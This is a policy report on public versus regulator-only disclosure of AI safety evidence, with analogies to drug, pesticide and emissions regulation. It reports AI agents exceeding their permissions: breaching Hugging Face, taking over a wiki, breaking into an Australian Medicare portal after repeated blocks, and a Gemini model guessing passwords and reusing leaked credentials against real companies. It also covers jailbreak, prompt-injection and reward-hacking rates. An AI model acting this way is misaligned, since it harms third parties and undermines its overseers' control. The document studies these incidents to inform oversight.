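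Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that. For any one test, Google's report at least partly met at most five of the 19 criteria that applied. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, and OpenAI's at most 11 of 20. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully explained how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

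These omissions can change how a reader understands the risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the new level was worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other published work. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test, but the comparisons with experts are still much more informative overall than Google's own.

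They also noticed a problem with how OpenAI had tested o3 on virology. OpenAI asked o3 to pick one correct answer to each question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so they couldn't show the improvement.

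SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored its advice. A gain of nine points also doesn't show that o3 was dangerous. But the case illustrates why outsiders need several kinds of evidence at once. Reed and colleagues needed OpenAI's scores and its description of the format, and SecureBio needed the test and access to both models. If OpenAI had given its result only to a regulator, the regulator would have had to notice the weakness by itself, and SecureBio would not have known there was a result to question.

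Bowen and colleagues looked at whether companies had tested their models both before and after adding safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with the model. A test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could do. The four possible combinations call for different responses:

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lacks dangerous abilities** | Low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards | Acceptable for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
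| **Model has dangerous abilities** | Controlled access may be acceptable; theft and tampering are the main dangers | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Companies rarely reported dangerous-ability tests of a model both with safeguards and in a low-refusal version. In the reports on 2024 models that Bowen and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI reported both for o1. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said that the model refused more often than its predecessors but did not give the rate. Anthropic reported results only for a low-refusal version of its model. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test.

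Bowen and colleagues also found an inconsistency in a study by Meta, which described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though the models still refused requests. Meta may therefore have underestimated what the models could do. Outsiders could see the inconsistency only because Meta had published the refusals along with its conclusion.

As a remedy, they propose that companies tell the public at least whether each model crossed its thresholds, and give full methods and results to government institutes when publishing them would be dangerous. The institutes would then write public summaries. This is better than publishing only a conclusion. But if OpenAI had reported its virology result this way, outsiders would probably not have found the problem with the test format, because a threshold result doesn't show whether the test could still distinguish between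 models.

Some of the missing detail would be easy to publish safely. Reed and colleagues noted that Anthropic had used 33 private questions on biological weapons without publishing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or the kind of planning an attacker would need. OpenAI had already published a sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, in its January 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats. Keeping test questions private protects them from ending up in a model's training data, but publishing one of the 33 would reveal very little.

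### Testing released models without the documents

When a developer publishes no evidence, outsiders can still test whatever it has released. Bowen and colleagues did this with four models from 2024. To estimate what the models knew, they first asked roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

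GPT-4o and o1 scored highest on the multiple-choice test, with 70 to 75% of answers correct, against about 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models with 10 to 15%. Neither test alone would have shown that o1 had about as much knowledge as GPT-4o but much better safeguards. The second test had only 39 requests, so 10 to 15% is about four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues presented the figures as an illustration, not as a judgment of the models.

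Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety start-up launched in December 2026, does something similar on a much larger scale. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish the results. At launch, the website had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November.

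These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But iAfrica reported that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

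The tracker also covers how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. For example, it measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without really completing it. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and its Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. Anyone choosing a model can use these figures, and developers with bad scores now have a public reason to improve. But outsiders can't tell from the scores alone whether Google fixed the problem in Neon or whether Neon is better at recognising a test.

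Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it rates, which raises a question about its independence. The results give no sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result of any model. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was reading took control of it within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to stop developers training on them, so outsiders can't replicate its tests exactly. But they can write similar tests and run them on the same models, which they could not do with a model that only a regulator had examined.

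Testing a released model also reveals little about what it can do without safeguards. The multiple-choice questions that Bowen and colleagues used partly avoid this problem, but answering a question correctly is different from guiding someone through a long procedure. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap in their trial, where models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave beginners modest help at best. To measure the danger from a stolen or jailbroken model, researchers need the version without safeguards or the developer's detailed results from testing it.

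Researchers still cannot examine models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists unless the company discloses it.

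## How do journalists and campaign groups use safety evidence, and do developers respond?

Journalists and campaign groups rarely rerun a developer's tests. They compare what a company promised with what it did, rank companies, give legislators something to ask about, and file complaints. Most of this takes less technical skill than reanalysing a trial. Some of it works even when a company has published no results, as long as its promise was public.

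In 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI skipped the system card for GPT-4.1. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* contrasted this with the companies' commitment to the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models. Some people argued that the commitment didn't require a report to come out at the same time as the model, so Google may have technically kept it. But for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model. Critics noticed the missing reports because they were supposed to be public. If the companies had promised to send them to an agency instead, only the agency would have known that one was late.

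### Ranking companies and counting tests

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers from A+ to F. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+, partly because Anthropic had run the only trials of biological risk with human participants. OpenAI came second, ahead of Google DeepMind, and received credit for testing models before adding safeguards and for being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

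A ranking like this partly measures openness. Another company could have had a better whistleblowing policy and kept it private. A developer that sent an excellent risk report to the AI Office and published nothing would probably look much like one that had never written a report. This weakens the ranking as a measure of safety, but it also gives companies a reason to publish. The graders partly address the problem by sending companies a survey. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, three of them about internal use of models. But the companies write their own answers, and outsiders can't check an answer about a model they have never seen.

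Published documents also let outsiders gather figures on the whole industry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to those who ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some outside evaluators took money from developers they were helping to evaluate. A journalist who reads that a model has passed "independent testing" can use these findings to ask who did the testing and who funded it. The count leaves out undisclosed evaluators and funders, so it depends on how complete the system cards are.

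### Official questions and complaints

Officials who can demand answers often rely on public material to decide what to ask. On August 4, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, citing press reports and drawing on Hugging Face's technical report. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the same breach and asked for documents by October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he quoted findings from the outside reviewers' published assessment about how the agents had coordinated, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model involved. He knew which details to press for because the redactions were visible.

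Campaign groups can also go to the police or a prosecutor. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent as having "high capability" in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to get that rating. The campaign group PauseAI then asked the Australian Federal Police to investigate the company under the country's biological weapons law, as Information Age reported.

OpenAI had published the rating itself, and a company that had given the same rating only to an agency would not have faced the complaint. If disclosure leads to police referrals, companies have a reason to disclose less. A legal duty to publish would reduce that problem, because companies could no longer gain an advantage by staying quiet.

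### The Midas Project's complaint under California law

California's SB 53 made some of these promises legally binding. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about whether they do. A month later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The dispute could become the first test of these provisions, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

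In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, and the company wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

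OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the system card had clarified it. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and the company's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was using substitute tests until it developed better ones.

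The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked autonomy. It added that the company should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument about autonomy, because it depends on tests that OpenAI considers provisional. The complaint about timing is harder for OpenAI to answer, because it published its narrower reading of the promise in the same document that announced the model, when it already needed that reading to be correct. A violation could cost millions of dollars, but California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026)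 reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use. Their questions don't prove the February complaint right, but they suggest that the promise the Midas Project picked was worth watching.

If OpenAI had sent the framework and the system card only to an agency, the public would probably never have heard about this. The Midas Project compared these two public documents and had no leaked documents or test results of its own. An agency could have made the same comparison, but it might have accepted OpenAI's narrower reading, and outsiders would not have known that the promise had changed.

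Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires very little, since a company chooses its own plan and may change it. Enforcing published promises may therefore lead companies to write vaguer ones. OpenAI's defence relied partly on the ambiguity of the wording.

### Google's Gemini model and the three companies

In May 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers, ran a hacking exercise in which a Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. A real company had the same name, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection. In one run, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to get into other companies' systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*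 that, according to Google, the model stopped each time once it realised it had reached a real company.

Irregular told the affected developers about the incidents in late July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publicly disclosed similar incidents from Irregular's tests, but Google did not. Google told the three breached companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's story. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also reported that Google had notified the authorities. The public learned about the breaches on September 18, about seven weeks after Google did, because the Journal had contacted Google that week.

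In this case, a developer reported to the government, and the report stayed private until a newspaper found the story. Neither California's law nor the European Code would have changed that, because neither requires companies to publish their incident reports. The breaches also probably fell below California's reporting threshold, since they injured nobody.

Google said it had not needed to disclose the incidents because the model did no harm and stopped by itself. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which security researchers look for flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak, because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look, and these three had not. A better argument for Google is that the companies with the most urgent need to know did know, but other people could have used the information too. Researchers who study how models behave in tests would want to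 know when the model worked out that its target was real, and how many passwords it had tried by then. Google said the model was not its newest but did not name it, so outsiders could not test whether it would do this again.

The publicity got Google to admit what had happened, but it doesn't seem to have led to the fix. Irregular told Axios it had fixed all known problems on its side "weeks ago". Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) noted that Irregular had already explained the mix-up over the name in an earlier report. Axios also heard from a person familiar with the matter that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which suggests the fault was not all Irregular's. Outsiders could compare the companies' accounts only because most developers had published one.

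### OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal

Two weeks before Google's admission, journalists had pushed OpenAI to change how it discloses incidents. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had treated the wiki incident as a research finding about misaligned behaviour, but the Hugging Face incident as a security breach. By September 18, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines of six business days to publish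 incidents that were ready for disclosure and 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation.

By then OpenAI had told an Australian agency about another breach that was not yet public. The dates in the table come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
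|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
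| September 11 | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| September 17 | The agency briefs advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out |
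| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| November 23 | Gallagher releases the documents at the request of Senator Fatima Payman |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and the government knew for another 14 before it told the public. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. His criticism was fair, but the government was also slow. The country's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email. That day, someone in Gallagher's office asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. A Services Australia official said no and offered to get in touch the following week, but the institute's general manager soon contacted him instead.

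Officials also seem to have underestimated how much the breach mattered. They told the minister in a briefing that it was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications. Six days later, Albanese set up a taskforce, referred the breach to a parliamentary committee and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The officials were probably right about the data, since the portal held statistics and nobody had found evidence that the agent reached patient records. But in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese described an agent that met repeated blocks, looked for ways round them, and wrote files to a government server, which matters for AI safety even if the agent found only spending figures.

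In this case, a report to an agency reached the public within two weeks, but it could easily have taken longer. On September 18, a member of Gallagher's staff read about OpenAI's new deadlines and asked whether the company would publish the Medicare breach. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. He may have had good reasons, since his team was still checking the logs and announcing a flaw too early can help other attackers. But the documents show that officials were also thinking about media coverage.

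Albanese said he went public because people had a right to know. When a journalist asked whether the timing also suited his proposals for AI rules, he answered that the government had needed time to establish the facts. Both motives may have played a part. A government less interested in regulating AI might have kept quiet, and Australians would then have had to wait for OpenAI or a journalist to tell them. Even after the announcement, the public learned only through a senator's request that an official had wanted a say over what OpenAI published.

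### How often do developers act on outside findings?

These cases all made the news, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens when outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked at the wider record in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

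| What they counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 | |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Significant findings with a specific, documented company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
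| Significant findings without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |
| Findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

Each of the 211 findings had to be empirical and concern a model or developer that readers could identify. The Belfer Center researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to judge whether a finding might be a credible hazard, and they set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They counted a company response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and link it explicitly to the finding.

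These figures could suggest that keeping findings confidential changes little, because companies publicly answer only one in seven serious ones. Publicity also has no legal force, and only one of the 211 findings led to a binding action. An agency that can order a company to fix a problem may achieve more in private than the 449 public reports have.

But the study can't show that companies ignored the other 154 findings. The researchers reported only that they found limited public evidence of a response. A company might fix a problem without mentioning it, or mention the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the problem, perhaps because crediting them can look like a legal admission. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Still, to have dealt with even half of the 179 findings, companies would need to have quietly fixed 65 of the 154,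 or about 42%. Some quiet fixes are likely, but that many would mean companies often passed up credit they could easily have claimed.

The study also does not compare public findings with confidential ones. To conclude that secrecy does little harm, we would need to know how often developers fix problems that only an agency knows about. That rate could be higher than the rate for public findings, because agencies have more power, or lower, because the public is not watching. Only an agency could calculate it, including fixes that developers never announced. But the agency would have to be willing to publish the result, and outsiders would have to trust its judgement of which findings were serious and which responses were adequate.

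The Belfer Center researchers could do their count only because evaluators' reports, developers' frameworks and companies' statements were all public. They used the reports to identify problems, the frameworks to decide which were serious, and the statements to look for responses. Regulator-only disclosure would remove at least the evaluators' reports for any finding it covered. Google's breaches show how easily a case can stay out of public view. Irregular had repaired its tests, and the authorities and the victims knew about the breaches, but without the Journal's story nobody could have included Gemini in a count of incidents or asked whether Google had changed anything.

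The researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Requiring public responses would also fix the main weakness in the researchers' figures, because companies that had repaired problems quietly would have to say so.

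## When have outsiders caught errors that regulators missed in other industries?

Companies that make drugs, pesticides and cars have sent safety evidence to regulators for decades, and regulators have kept much of it confidential. In four well-known cases, outsiders obtained some of that evidence or produced their own. These cases show what kinds of flaw a competent agency can miss and how much outsiders needed to see to find them. But famous cases can't show how often outsiders are right or how often they waste a regulator's time.

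### Oseltamivir: a claim that one agency had already rejected

The Swiss company Roche sells the flu drug oseltamivir as Tamiflu. In the 2000s, governments stockpiled it for a future pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications such as pneumonia. Much of the published support for that belief came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

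In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this article without seeing the trials behind it. The Cochrane reviewers then asked Roche for its clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators. A single report can run to thousands of pages and includes the trial plan, methods, full results and accounts of patients who became seriously ill. Roche did not hand over the full reports until 2013.

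Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on these reports and on regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults who took it. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Many of the trials had not confirmed pneumonia with a proper diagnosis, so the claim about complications was weak.

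The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received detailed trial reports years earlier and had not let Roche claim that the drug prevented complications. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told American doctors that it did, and European regulators had approved similar wording. The reviewers had therefore repeated some of the FDA's work without having its full reasoning. The FDA had read the evidence carefully, but its doubts had not reached the people buying and prescribing the drug.

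The review did not show that oseltamivir is useless. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, both sides now broadly agree that it shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy people. Researchers have no randomised trials of severe outcomes to pool, but observational studies consistently suggest that the drug reduces deaths among severely ill patients. The paper still recommends it for patients in hospital with confirmed flu. In 2017, the World Health Organization moved the drug to a lower tier of its list of essential medicines.

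### Rosiglitazone: 26 unpublished trials

The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Sold by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) as Avandia, it became the best-selling diabetes drug in the world. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, noted two warnings in the small studies done before approval. The drug raised "bad" cholesterol by an average of 18.6%, and patients who took it had about 1.8 times the rate of heart problems caused by poor blood flow. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.9 to 3.6, so chance could explain the difference. European regulators required GSK to run a trial of the drug's effects on the heart after approval, but the FDA approved it without that condition.

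Outsiders got the rosiglitazone data because of a lawsuit about another drug. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for hiding trials of an antidepressant in children, and GSK settled by agreeing to post summaries of its trials in an online register. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski searched this register, the FDA's website and medical journals. They screened 116 trials and kept 42 for *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007). They found 35 of the 42 through GSK's register, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal.

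There were 86 heart attacks among the 15,560 patients assigned to rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among the 12,283 others (0.59%). The slightly lower rate with the drug is misleading because it comes from adding up patients from different trials. One large trial, which ran for much longer than most, supplied 24% of all the comparison patients but only 9% of those on rosiglitazone. People have more heart attacks over several years than over six months, so this trial inflated the comparison group's total.

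Nissen and Wolski avoided the problem by comparing the two groups within each trial and then combining the results. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. The odds of death from heart disease and related causes were 1.64 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

They acknowledged that reclassifying a few heart attacks could change the result. The summaries they worked from did not record when each heart attack happened, or whether the same patient had a heart attack and later died, so they couldn't use the most powerful statistical methods. They called on GSK to give the full data to an outside academic centre, and pointed out that the FDA also held reports the public couldn't see. Nissen declared that he had received research funding from several drug companies,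 including Takeda, which sold a competing diabetes drug, so readers could take that into account.

GSK had done a similar analysis in 2005 and shared the results with the FDA in 2006. The agency was still reviewing the issue when Nissen and Wolski published. In this case too, officials knew about the possible danger before doctors and patients did. The public learned more in February 2010, when the US Senate Finance Committee released a 334-page investigation that included internal company emails (Nissen, 2010, *Setting the RECORD Straight*).

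According to MDedge, a medical news site, the controversy led the FDA in 2008 to require studies of heart risk for new diabetes drugs. In 2010, European authorities suspended sales of Avandia, and the FDA restricted it to patients in a special programme. In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data on the drug and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million.

The original estimate was probably too high. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013, after a new analysis of the trial that Europe had required found no greater risk than with standard drugs, though critics dispute how GSK ran that trial. Other researchers later got individual patients' records from 33 of GSK's trials. They counted more heart attacks than the summaries had shown, but estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 25%, with a confidence interval that just included no effect.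 The increase in heart failure was clearer, at 60%. The outsiders were right that the drug was riskier for the heart than its approval had suggested, but the heart-attack result that made the news remains uncertain.

### What drug regulators publish now

Since October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has had a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit. Anyone who registers on its website can read them. Companies must remove information that could identify patients. They may also propose redacting commercially sensitive material, but the EMA decides whether to allow it. The agency reported that in the policy's first year it accepted commercial redactions on about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages, though companies had asked for many more.

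The policy gives outsiders roughly what the Cochrane reviewers fought to get, but not the individual patient records that the later rosiglitazone researchers used. It has also been easy to interrupt. In 2018, the EMA suspended publication, except for Covid-19 medicines, while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It restarted in September 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances. For many medicines approved during the suspension, outsiders have to request the reports one by one.

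The US FDA has started to publish its rejections. When it decides not to approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. Until 2025, the public usually saw such a letter only if the drug was later approved, and often not even then. In July 2025, the FDA released more than 200 letters about products it had since approved. That September, it released 89 more and said it would publish new ones soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed.

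Outsiders had good reason to want the letters. When the FDA's own staff compared earlier letters with the companies' public statements, they found that the companies had left out about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA asked for a new trial, about 40% of the announcements didn't mention it. Staff may write less candidly if they expect publication, but investors and patients can now check a company's statements against the letters. The government has not published a similar letter about Claude Mythos 5.

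### Pesticides: a number hidden by an average

Chlorpyrifos was one of the world's most widely used insecticides. In 1998, a laboratory working for its maker, Dow, finished a study of whether exposure in the womb and shortly after birth harmed rats' brains. The laboratory reported harm only at the highest dose, which had also made the mothers ill, and suggested that undernourishment had made the pups' brains smaller. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia accepted the study.

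In *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) started from a published summary suggesting that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, was smaller in young female rats at every dose. They then used freedom-of-information law to get the full report and its raw data.

If undernourishment were the cause, every part of the brain should have shrunk about as much as the whole. To show that this had happened, the laboratory had averaged the reductions across the brain regions and compared the average with the loss of brain weight. But an average can hide damage to one region. For example, if one of nine measurements fell by 10% and the other eight did not change, the average would fall by only 1.1%. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had called the laboratory's calculation an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation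 of the data", but they apparently did not make the company correct it.

Mie and colleagues divided the height of each young pup's cerebellum by the weight of its brain. At the low and middle doses, this ratio was 8 to 11% lower than in unexposed pups, in both sexes, even though the mothers showed no general signs of poisoning. These differences were statistically significant, although there were only six animals of each sex at each dose. At the highest dose, the cerebellum and the whole brain had shrunk by similar amounts, so the ratio looked almost normal. Mie and colleagues also found that the laboratory had failed to detect any effect on behaviour from lead, a known brain poison it had used to check its methods.

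Scientists from Dow, its successor Corteva and the laboratories replied in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019). They explained that the laboratory had prepared brain tissue from the low-dose and middle-dose pups 39 days after tissue from the unexposed and high-dose pups. Tissue shrinks in preservative, so the delay alone could have made the cerebellum look smaller in the low-dose and middle-dose groups. This is a serious objection, because such shrinkage would produce the same pattern that Mie and colleagues had found. But the delay should also have shrunk other parts of the brain in those groups, and anyone with the raw data can check whether it did.

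The dispute reached the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which evaluates pesticides for the EU, while it was deciding whether chlorpyrifos still met the rules. Spain, which led the evaluation, had proposed that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight did not harm the pups. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), the experts paid particular attention to the reanalysis, and all but one agreed that even the lowest dose tested, 0.3 milligrams, had harmed the pups. US officials had also set the lowest harmful dose at 0.3 milligrams in 2000, partly because they lacked brain measurements at that dose.

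EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for approval, and the EU's approval ended in January 2020. The reanalysis was only one reason. The experts also could not rule out that the insecticide damages DNA, and studies of children exposed before birth had pointed to harm.

### Studies that companies gave to one agency and not another

Outsiders can also find missing studies by comparing what two agencies have received. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) described a 2001 study in which a form of the weedkiller glyphosate affected the activity of young rats. One of the companies now seeking renewed EU approval for glyphosate sponsored the study, but the companies' application did not include it.

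Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, identified 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that companies had given to the EPA, and checked whether the companies' latest EU applications included them. Nine (26%) were missing, although EU law required companies to include every study or justify leaving it out. Mie and Rudén could not establish why. In some cases, the applicant was a different company from the one that had paid for the study and may not have known about it.

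| Pesticide | Date of study | How EU or national authorities learned of it | Effect on regulation by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | 2005 and 2007 | Austrian officials asked for it | Lower limits on safe intake |
| Ethoprophos | 2004 | EFSA noticed that it was missing | Contributed to the end of EU approval |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | German officials learned of it around 2017 | Contributed to a formal hazard classification |
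| Fluazinam | 2005 | Officials found it by 2021 | Possible; review continuing |
| Fenamiphos | 2004 | Mie and Rudén, 2018 | None |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | 2001 | Mie and Rudén, 2022 | Possible; review continuing |
| Buprofezin | About 2002 | Mie and Rudén, 2022 | Unknown |
| Pyridaben | 2007 | Mie and Rudén, 2022 | Possible; review continuing |
| Fenamidone | 2005 | Mie and Rudén, 2022 | Possible; EU approval had already ended |

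Outsiders look less effective in the table than in the headline figure, because officials found four of the nine studies, including all three that had changed a decision by 2023. But officials had taken years to find them, and most of the studies Mie and Rudén reported had only just reached EFSA. The researchers also showed that the gaps were recurring, a pattern that an official who noticed one missing study would have had no particular reason to investigate.

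Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new pesticide studies before or when they start them. EFSA can now compare the studies a company began with those it submitted. The rule does not cover older studies. These will make up most of the evidence for years, since only four of the 318 EU-approved substances were new in the previous five years. A similar register of planned AI tests would help an agency notice when a developer left out an unwelcome result.

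Mie and Rudén could make their comparison because the EPA's reviews and the summaries of the European applications were both public. If an AI developer gave the AI Office a Model Report and gave the US government a different set of results, and both agencies kept their files confidential, only the developer could see the difference. The chlorpyrifos method would also fail in California, where public-records requests can't reach the confidential filings.

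### Volkswagen: the cars that recognised the test

The EPA held accurate laboratory results showing that Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs. The company had programmed the cars to recognise the test conditions and turn their pollution controls fully on only then, so the agency would not have found the fraud by rereading its file.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. In 2013, they fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them through Californian cities, over hills and along motorways. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Its results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the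 road and that the equipment was not simply giving high readings.

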